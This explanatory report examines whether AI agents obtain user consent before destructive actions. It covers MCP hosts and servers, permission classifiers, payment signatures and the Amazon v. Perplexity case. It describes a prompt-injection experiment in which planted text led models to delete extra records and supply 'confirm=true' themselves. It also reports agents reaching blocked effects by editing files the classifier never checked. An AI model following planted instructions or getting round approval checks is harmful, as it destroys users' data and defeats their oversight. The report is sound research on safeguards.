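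Even servers that ask for consent often go ahead without the user's answer. The researchers found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, 30 proceed without confirmation, and 38 refuse. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server MUST NOT send a kind of question the client doesn't support, but the specification doesn't settle whether the server should then proceed or refuse.

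In one registry server, a tool that erases a whole database requests the user's confirmation through the host, but proceeds if the host can't relay the request. The host Cline doesn't relay such requests and doesn't prompt the user itself by default, so a Cline user could lose the database without being asked. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off their own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't.

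### Pairing tools with hosts

A call needs a person's approval if either the tool or the host asks for it. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. No approval would be needed in 60.7% of the pairs with applications, or in 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts.

The host determines most of these outcomes, so the result depends heavily on which hosts are in the sample. In the pairs with applications, the host's own prompt accounts for 31.9% and a question from the server for only 2.9%. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%, almost exactly the share expected if none of the seven let a destructive call run unchecked. But the researchers had to rely on documentation for these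 products, and they don't count a call as unapproved if a classifier checks it.

The study also counts every pair equally, so its results are not shares of users or calls. An application with a thousand users counts as much as one with ten million, and a tool that nobody calls still counts. The study shows the default behavior of popular software. Users can make it stricter by turning on an approval step or looser by clicking "always allow", but many will keep the defaults.

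### Why another study found 37%

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub. Of the 1,714 they could classify, 638 (37.2%) include a step that holds a tool call until the user responds. They developed their categories by reading 50 applications, then used a language model to classify the rest from up to 20 files each. When they checked 30 applications by hand, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

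Yao and colleagues found that eight of 25 applications (32%) ask the user under fixed rules. This is similar to Majeed and colleagues' figure, but Majeed and colleagues count an approval step if it exists in the code, while Yao and colleagues count it only if it is on by default. Both studies include an application called 5ire. Majeed and colleagues give it as an example of one that asks before each call, while Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. A setting, a change between versions, or a mistake in one of the studies could explain the difference.

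The samples differ too. Majeed and colleagues included any project with at least ten stars, and nearly a third of their applications are developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants. For the same set of applications, their method should give a figure at least as high as the default-based one, because an application must have a step for that step to be on by default.

Their study also found that 77.2% of the applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. The most common combination, in 40.0% of the applications, is this switch and a log of the agent's actions, with no approval step. A fifth of the applications have neither a switch nor an approval step, so the model can call any connected tool.

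### A broken rule or a declined recommendation?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools page says only that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts, so a host without an approval step does not follow a recommendation but breaks none of MCP's absolute rules.

Some developers have good reasons not to ask for consent. The maintainers of an SDK can't know whether the finished application will have a user present, and a workflow platform such as n8n may run jobs at night. It is harder to think of a good reason for a chat program whose user is present. Neither study can distinguish considered exceptions from oversights.

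The lower-case consent clause in MCP's overview is stricter, though it may not bind anyone. Under the looser reading of that clause, a user who switches on a file server has consented to the agent's use of the server's tools. Most of the applications in Majeed and colleagues' study would satisfy this reading, although few users who switch on a server have a particular deletion in mind. The one-fifth of applications with neither a switch nor an approval step would probably satisfy neither reading.

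Servers have even less of a duty, since the specification only permits them to ask the user for information ("MAY"). A server's developers can therefore conform while relying on the host to ask, even though the host's developers can also conform without asking.

### The cost of asking more often

Yao and colleagues calculated how three changes would affect the 25 applications, and the table gives the results. "Harmless" tools are those that the search program flagged but the labellers judged not to be destructive.

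| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs in which the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool's annotations mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

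Better support for servers' questions would achieve little, because few servers ask any. If servers refused to act without an answer, most destructive tools would stop working in most applications. Servers would sometimes refuse calls that the user had already approved in the host, because they can't see that approval.

Changing the hosts' defaults would do far more. The MCP specification already treats a tool as destructive unless its annotations say otherwise, so a host that asked about every unlabelled tool would be following that assumption. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose servers label them as safe. The true figure is probably larger, since it rose to at least 10.6% across all hosts when Yao and colleagues included the tools their search program had missed.

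This default relies on the servers' own labels, so a host that applied it to every server would break MCP's rule on untrusted annotations. It would also trigger prompts for four in five of the harmless tools instead of one in three. Server developers could lower that share by labelling their read-only tools correctly.

### How carefully people answer

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. They could be approving carelessly, or they could be checking carefully and finding that nearly every action is safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command, although some of those rejections are probably requests for changes.

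Anthropic also ran an experiment to distinguish careful approval of permission prompts from habitual approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

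The testers had less to lose than most users because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but one would expect fatigue to cause a decline over a session. The decline is directly relevant to Yao and colleagues' trade-off, because people may pay less attention to each question if hosts ask more often.

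*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among developers. Of the 203 coding-agent users it surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The highest figure for a single type was 36%, for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which would include most MCP calls. Even for reading passwords and other sensitive files, the figure was 21%.

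Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

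Some prompts don't give even a careful user enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

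Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust, and the Anthropic figures don't establish that users have a settled wish for less control.

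### Classifiers in place of prompts

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default on most of Claude Code's paid plans in August 2026. Interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

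Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mechanism. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

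OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

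The developers of both products have published error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Claude Code: the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% | Not given |
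| Claude Code: Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Code: the same requests, only actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex: artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | Not given |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing it with their own figures, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with many similarly named jobs, some of which belong to other people. They also tested the version available in April, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

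The study's most useful finding is that more than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for cancelling jobs or deleting stored data was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed them, with the same effect. Nothing suggests it was trying to evade the classifier. A rule about a named tool would likewise miss an agent that achieved the same effect another way.

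In the experiment with testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the tester had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent evidence that auto mode withstands prompt injection.

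### Can a classifier's approval count as consent?

The argument for counting auto mode as consent is that people often consent to a policy instead of to each act under it, as when they set up a direct debit. A user who chooses auto mode has arguably agreed in advance to whatever the classifier allows. The classifier also checks whether the user's own messages authorise the action. If someone has written "delete the three old drafts in this folder", asking them again adds little. Without auto mode, users often approve prompts they haven't read, which satisfies the wording of a consent rule but does little for its purpose.

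However, the user gives consent, and a classifier can only predict whether they would. A bank that correctly guesses a customer would approve a payment still doesn't have the customer's authorisation. The delegation argument also depends on a choice that many users haven't made. Auto mode is now the default, and users who had set no preference got a notice in the product before their new sessions switched to it.

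The classifier's errors also count against the first view. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that got through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the scope of the user's consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. So the classifier is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to, and its approval is a fair reading of the user's consent only if that judgement is sound.

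If the rule requires the user to approve each deletion, a deletion that only the classifier approved is a violation, because the trace contains no "allow" from the user. If the rule accepts standing permission, a tester would have to judge whether the user's earlier words covered the deletion, and two testers might disagree. Because the classifier is a model, its violation rate also has to be estimated from repeated runs. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to offer deterministic guarantees.

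It seems better to treat the classifier as a safeguard and keep the word "consent" for the user's decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the sandbox and the approval policy stay the same and only the reviewer changes. A specification could require the host to record who the reviewer was, so nobody mistakes a model's approval for a person's. It could also reserve the review of some actions for the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

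A classifier might improve consent if it selected the few actions that users are asked to approve. Three questions in 10,000 actions are much easier to take seriously than 720. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this, because its testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, with no warning. An experiment that showed people only the commands the classifier had flagged, with its reasons, would test whether they refuse more of them.

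## What can be done about clients that ignore the rules?

The companies that carry out an agent's actions can refuse to act without proof that the user approved, even though nobody can stop a developer from building a client without an approval step. The web's history suggests that voluntary rules last only while breaking them has consequences. Payment companies have begun to require proof of approval for purchases, using signatures that the client can't produce by itself. A signed agent identity doesn't prove approval, because it shows only where a request came from.

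### What a server can see

A noncompliant client is software that implements a protocol well enough to work but ignores some of its requirements. Making one for MCP takes little effort. A developer can copy an open-source host, delete the code that asks the user for approval, and connect it to the same servers, which will receive the same well-formed calls. Often the developer doesn't need to delete anything, because most popular open-source hosts have no approval step by default.

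A server gains little protection by requiring the model to confirm that the user approved an action. Yao and colleagues ran agents on five low-cost models against a harmless server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete one old note, but text planted in the list of notes contained an instruction to delete some tax records as well. In one version, the deletion tool ran only if the call contained the argument "confirm=true", which the planted text didn't mention. In 127 of 169 attempts at the extra deletion, the models supplied the argument themselves and the deletion succeeded. One model never followed the planted instruction, but when it deleted the note the user had asked it to delete, it usually set "confirm=true" on its first call, before the server had requested it.

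Evidence of approval therefore has to come from outside the model, and also from outside the host if the server doesn't trust the host.

### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Website owners have faced the same problem since the 1990s. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages it doesn't want crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) to visit. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. RFC 9309 says that a crawler that has downloaded the file MUST follow the rules it can parse. It also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization, so a crawler that ignores them can still fetch the pages.

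Search engines had a reason to comply because they wanted site owners' cooperation, and the owners wanted visitors. That bargain is weaker for AI companies, whose products can answer a question without sending anyone to the site. TollBit (2025), which sells bot monitoring and content licensing, reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. If that is a share of all requests, as the wording suggests, the share among requests for forbidden pages must be higher. TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, reported in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), covers only bots that fetch individual pages for AI products, so it doesn't show whether the trend continued.

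TollBit has a commercial interest in alarming publishers, and academic findings are milder. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations due to impostors, and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot.

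Some of the disagreement is about which bots the rule covers. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, an article by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, quotes OpenAI's documentation on the bot that visits pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. OpenAI writes that because a person started the request, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic says in its documentation that all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI's position has some basis, since RFC 9309 addresses automatic crawlers and a person who clicks a link doesn't consult robots.txt. But any agent developer could make the same argument, and a MUST is of little use if developers can decide that it doesn't apply to their agents.

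Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has added a line to robots.txt that lets sites state separate preferences for search, AI training and AI input. This makes the request more precise but no more binding. Many sites have stopped relying on requests and now block or redirect AI bots. TollBit counted a 336% rise in such sites over a year.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

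Do Not Track was a similar signal from users to websites. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, and by the end of 2012 every major browser could add "DNT: 1" to its requests to say that the user didn't want to be tracked. No US law required websites to honor it. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

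The W3C tried for years to agree on what "tracking" meant in Do Not Track. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertising companies argued that they needn't honour it because a default didn't express a user's choice. The W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without finishing the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, partly because trackers could use it to help recognise a browser, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

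Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is almost the same technology as Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. But Californians already had a legal right to opt out of the sale of their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as an opt-out request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a chain of farm-supply stores, $1.35 million for violations that included a similar failure. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also require businesses to honour such signals, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer one.

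The legal duty made most of the difference, but two other features helped. The signal has a narrow meaning taken from the statute, which avoids most of the argument over what counts as "tracking". An investigator can also turn it on, visit a site and see whether the browser still sends data to advertisers. This test can't show whether the company sells the data later.

A consent rule for agents could easily copy the narrow meaning, but finding the violator is harder. A website has a fixed address and usually a company behind it, whereas a noncompliant client may be a script on someone's laptop.

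### Signed agent identity

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for websites to recognise automated clients. Browsers and bots already identify themselves with a line of text called the user-agent string, but anyone can copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes using a cryptographic signature instead. An agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address in the request. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then allow, limit or block whoever controls the address. The signature must cover at least the site's name or the full address of the page, so a signature made for one site won't work on another.

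A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the request. It doesn't establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". Someone who captures a signed request may be able to resend it until it expires. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address, which Meunier and Major don't try to prevent. Their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

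At present, WebMCP sites can't easily tell agents apart. Being able to do so would help with consent in one respect. If a shop noticed that customers using one agent kept cancelling orders they hadn't approved, it could block that agent without blocking all the others.

The work is behind schedule. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), called for finished specifications to go to the IETF's steering group in April 2026, but the group's first version of the signature protocol is dated 1 September. The charter also excludes authentication of the end user and methods for detecting bots that don't take part. It excludes access to content not meant for people, such as APIs, which seems to leave out most MCP servers.

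Some engineers worry about giving every bot a traceable name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their traffic without tying each request to a particular sender. This protects privacy better, but a user with a complaint would find it harder to trace the agent responsible.

### A signed purchase

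A payment protocol can require evidence about the user instead of the agent. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. It is built on mandates, digital statements that record what a user authorised and carry a signature. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a bicycle lamp. In simplified form, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent finds a lamp for €40 at Northside Cycles. The shop produces a cart with the item, price, delivery address and expiry time, and signs it.
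2. The agent passes the cart to the user's phone, which displays it. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a private key that never leaves its secure chip.
3. The agent sends the signed cart to the shop and the payment company, which check both signatures before any money moves.

The phone doesn't sign the cart directly. It first computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if any part of the input changes:

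*m* = H(cart ‖ payment method ‖ *n*)

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *m*)

Here ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, *n* is a number that the phone uses only once, *k* is the user's private key and *σ* is the signature. The payment company recomputes *m* from the order it is about to carry out and checks *σ* with the user's public key. If the shop has added a €4 fee, the hash is different and the check fails. If someone submits the same approval twice, the company recognises *n* and rejects the second payment.

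| Question about the purchase | Does the evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the shop offer this lamp for €40? | Yes, because the shop signed the cart |
| Did the user's key approve this cart and this price? | Yes |
| Does the approval cover a second lamp? | No, and the company can detect the reuse if it keeps a record of *n* |
| Did the phone display the cart that it signed? | Only if the phone's software is trustworthy |
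| Did the user read it? | No |
| Is it the lamp the user had in mind? | No |

Under MCP, a client loses nothing by not asking for the user's consent, but when a payment requires the user's signature, a client that doesn't ask can't complete the payment. The programs then need consent to work together. According to Nottingham, developers follow standards without anyone enforcing them when their programs need those standards to work together.

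This depends on who controls the key and on whether the user can trust the screen. If the host can use the key without the user's fingerprint, it can approve its own purchases, and the signature proves little. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sai Varun Kodathala and two co-authors, *Approve what, exactly?*, which attacks approval paths in AP2 and in MCP's own requests for user input. Its subtitle names the two things an approval needs: a binding to the action's effect and a display the user can trust.

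A user who won't be present can sign a mandate in advance, such as one for a lamp under €50 from either of two shops before Friday. The payment company can check the price, shop and date. In the September 2025 version of AP2, such a mandate also contains a description of the user's intent in ordinary language, which the agent writes and the user confirms. No bank can verify that a purchase fits a description like "a good lamp for commuting". The same difficulty arises when a classifier has to judge what a user's earlier words allowed.

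AP2 binds only the companies that adopt it, and Visa and Mastercard launched their own schemes in 2025. An agent that has the user's card number can also avoid all of these schemes by filling in an ordinary checkout page. Banks have a defence that works whether or not the client conforms. Since 2019, EU rules have required them to authenticate many online payments with a code tied to the exact amount and payee, so that changing either invalidates the code. There are exemptions, including one for many payments of up to €30, but a customer buying a €40 lamp will often have to approve the payment in the bank's own app, whatever browser or agent filled in the form.

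A file-storage company could demand a similar signature for deletions, over the names and contents of the files. MCP doesn't require or define one.

### Attesting the software

Attestation is cryptographic evidence about which software, device or key produced a message. Apple and Google already let developers check that a request comes from an unmodified copy of their phone app. An IETF draft from May 2026, listed in *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, would let client software prove its authenticity in a similar way when it asks for access to an account.

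In principle, attestation could show a server more about consent than a signed identity can. Suppose reviewers have read a host's code and confirmed that it holds every deletion for approval. If the user's computer can prove that it is running that exact code, the server can infer that the user approved any deletion request it receives. The proof would also have to cover the host's settings, because the same program sends deletions without asking the user when automatic approval is turned on.

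*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, the author's open-source project, which is a working version of part of this. It runs a gateway between the agent and its tools inside a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. The gateway checks each tool call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The processor signs a statement of which code and policy it loaded, and outsiders can check the resulting record without trusting the company that runs the machine. cMCP produces one signed record per session by default but can produce one per call.

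cMCP is still a preview for developers, and its records cover only the gateway. They show which tools the agent called and what the policy decided, not what the tool then did or whether the policy was a good one.

The hardware has limits too. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted signing keys from fully patched systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is a tolerable risk in a guarded data centre, but a user who wants to fake an attestation from their own host already has that access.

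### The objection from openness

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to ordinary browsing. A website could request a token through the browser, in which a third party, such as the operating system's maker, would vouch for the device and its software. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots and fake ad views.

Many developers, Mozilla and the makers of several smaller browsers objected that a site could use the tokens to turn away any browser the third party didn't recognise, including one that was new, modified or running on an unusual operating system. Google's engineers had considered having browsers withhold the token at random from a small share of requests, so that sites couldn't require it. The critics weren't persuaded, and Google withdrew the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a much narrower one for web content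 inside Android apps.

The objection applies at least as strongly to agents. People modify a host for many reasons. Some users may remove the approval prompts. Others may add stricter ones, adapt the interface for a blind colleague, or connect a model that runs on their own computer for privacy. A server that accepts only attested hosts shuts out all of these users. It also favours large companies, whose products will be on every server's list of approved software.

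Careless clients can also do real harm, since one person using such a client can lose a whole team's files. But attestation is a blunt way to prevent this because it checks the software rather than the action. A signed approval works with any client, including one the user wrote, as long as the user's key signed the request. This doesn't fully answer the objection to attestation, because a bank that accepts only keys stored in certain phones is relying on attestation again.

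The IETF takes the problem seriously. Its Web Bot Auth charter requires the working group to address effects on the openness of the web and to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

### A field that declares approval

Yao and colleagues suggest a much simpler change to MCP. A host would declare that it obtains human approval, and a server could then refuse destructive calls only from hosts that haven't declared this. Without this declaration, if every destructive tool required its own confirmation, the server would refuse a call that the user had just approved in the host in 14.4% of the study's pairings.

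The field is only a suggestion. Yao and colleagues assume that hosts are honest, but a dishonest host could fill it in falsely, which would make it as weak as Do Not Track. The host's code, not the model, must set the field, or it will fail as "confirm=true" did.

Even so, a declaration would be more useful than none. It is a specific factual claim, like accessiBe's, so a regulator could treat a false one as deception. It would also strengthen the case for adding a refusal test to MCP's suite, because sending a call the user refused would contradict the host's declaration of approval. The field could also indicate to the server whether the user or a classifier approved the call.

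### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners can also sue. In the leading American case, Amazon is trying to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its agents weren't welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it.

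Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the trial judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The judge relied on an earlier case in which Facebook won against a company that kept sending messages through Facebook's site after Facebook demanded that it stop.

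The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. Smith (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. On the facts before the court, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla had supported Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

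Smith's narrow ruling left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm its agent causes, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the decision concerns agents on the shopper's own machine. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs a browser in its developer's data centre.

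Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon is now trying to do so. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the day before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says the assistant can't see passwords.

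None of this litigation enforces the user's consent. Perplexity's users wanted the agent to shop for them, but Amazon refused. Amazon sells its own AI agents, and Perplexity describes the suit as an attempt to suppress a competitor. If courts give websites more power to exclude agents, some will use it against careless agents and some against rivals. A user who lost files to an unapproved deletion would need a different claim, for example that the developer was negligent or had advertised an approval step that didn't work.

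### How browsers police certificate authorities

The system behind the padlock in a browser is the best example of technical rules that are enforced. When someone visits their bank's website, the site presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, which confirms that the site's key belongs to the bank's domain. If an authority issued such a certificate to an attacker, the attacker could impersonate the bank. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities.

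The rules for certificate authorities, the Baseline Requirements, use the vocabulary of RFC 2119, just as robots.txt and MCP do. But browser makers can stop trusting an authority that violates them. In 2011 intruders used DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed it from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Google later phased out trust in Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after it improperly issued a series of certificates. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, not because of a break-in but because of years of compliance failures, including missed deadlines and broken promises to improve. Entrust sold its certificate business the following year.

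Public logs make violations visible. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in such logs. Each log arranges its certificates in a tree of hashes and signs the hash at the top, so its operator can't quietly change or delete an entry. Proving that a certificate is in a log of *N* entries takes about log₂ *N* hashes, or 30 for a billion certificates. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, which is how Google caught a Symantec subsidiary issuing one for google.com in 2015.

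An authority can't avoid this by keeping its certificates out of the logs, because Chrome will reject them. Every important violation also leaves a signed object that anyone can examine years later. Only a few browser makers have to act, and an authority they don't trust has almost nothing to sell.

Even here the power is limited, because punishing a larger offender harms more innocent people. Browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates over many months because removing it abruptly would have broken a large number of sites.

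### Which gatekeeper could do this for agents?

Consent violations are harder to expose than bad certificates. Certificates are public by design, but a public log of what people bought and deleted would be a serious breach of privacy. The log could instead store just hashes of approvals, but it would reveal a missing approval only if the server refused every call that lacked one. Enforcement therefore depends on companies that can withhold something an agent needs.

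| Possible gatekeeper | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and card networks | The payment | They see only purchases |
| Companies that hold users' files and accounts | The deletion, or the permission to delete | Each has to build its own approval step |
| App stores and makers of operating systems | Distribution of the host | Users can install many hosts without them |
| Model providers | Access to the model | They can't see the host's screen, and open-weight models are beyond their reach |
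| MCP's maintainers | A place in a tier or registry | Servers answer unlisted clients too |

Banks and card networks come closest to the position of browser makers. They are few, every card payment passes through them, and they bear some of the losses from fraud. They can also decide who pays for a disputed purchase. In many card schemes, a shop that skips authentication bears the loss if the customer later denies the payment, so the shop has a reason to require it.

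No single company has that position for files, but the company that stores them can protect its own users. It can give agents credentials that allow reading and editing but not deletion. It can also hold a deletion until the user confirms it on the company's own page or in its app, without relying on the host. Yao and colleagues count tools that do this as asking the user on any host, but such tools account for only about 1% of the pairings in the study. The main drawback is that a user whose host also asks must confirm the same deletion twice. The storage company can avoid the second confirmation for most files by keeping deleted files for 30 days and asking only before it erases something permanently.

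## What does an AI agent certificate establish?

Companies can refuse to use an AI agent without evidence that it is safe, and some vendors now offer a certificate as evidence. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, combines an annual audit with quarterly tests in which specialists try to make the agent misbehave. Its certificate is useful evidence that a vendor has a range of safeguards and that testers have attacked the agent. It doesn't establish that the agent gets consent before it acts, because human approval is optional under the standard.

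### The contents of AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, includes the text of that month's release of AIUC-1. The release has 51 requirements in six domains: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on society. The two society requirements concern misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons, such as chemical or biological weapons. The main evidence for meeting these two is test results from the company that developed the underlying model, so a vendor can rely largely on that company's work.

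Each requirement is a short instruction, followed by controls under the headings "control shoulds" and "control mays". There are no "control musts", but AIUC's "shoulds" are generally mandatory wherever the requirement applies to the agent, unlike a SHOULD under RFC 2119. Vendors can choose whether to include the supplemental "mays". Limebear, writing for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, counts 130 controls in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, half of them mandatory. The agent's capabilities determine which requirements apply, so a voice agent faces tests that a text agent doesn't.

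The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets vendors add the certificate to their entries in its public registry. It describes the evidence as "quarterly red-teaming and annual review of operational, legal and technical controls." An operational control might be a record of who approved a change, a legal control might be a policy on customers' data, and a technical control might be a setting that limits the agent's tools. Auditors can check all of these without watching the agent work. Evidence about the agent's behaviour comes mainly from the red-teaming, in which testers attack it.

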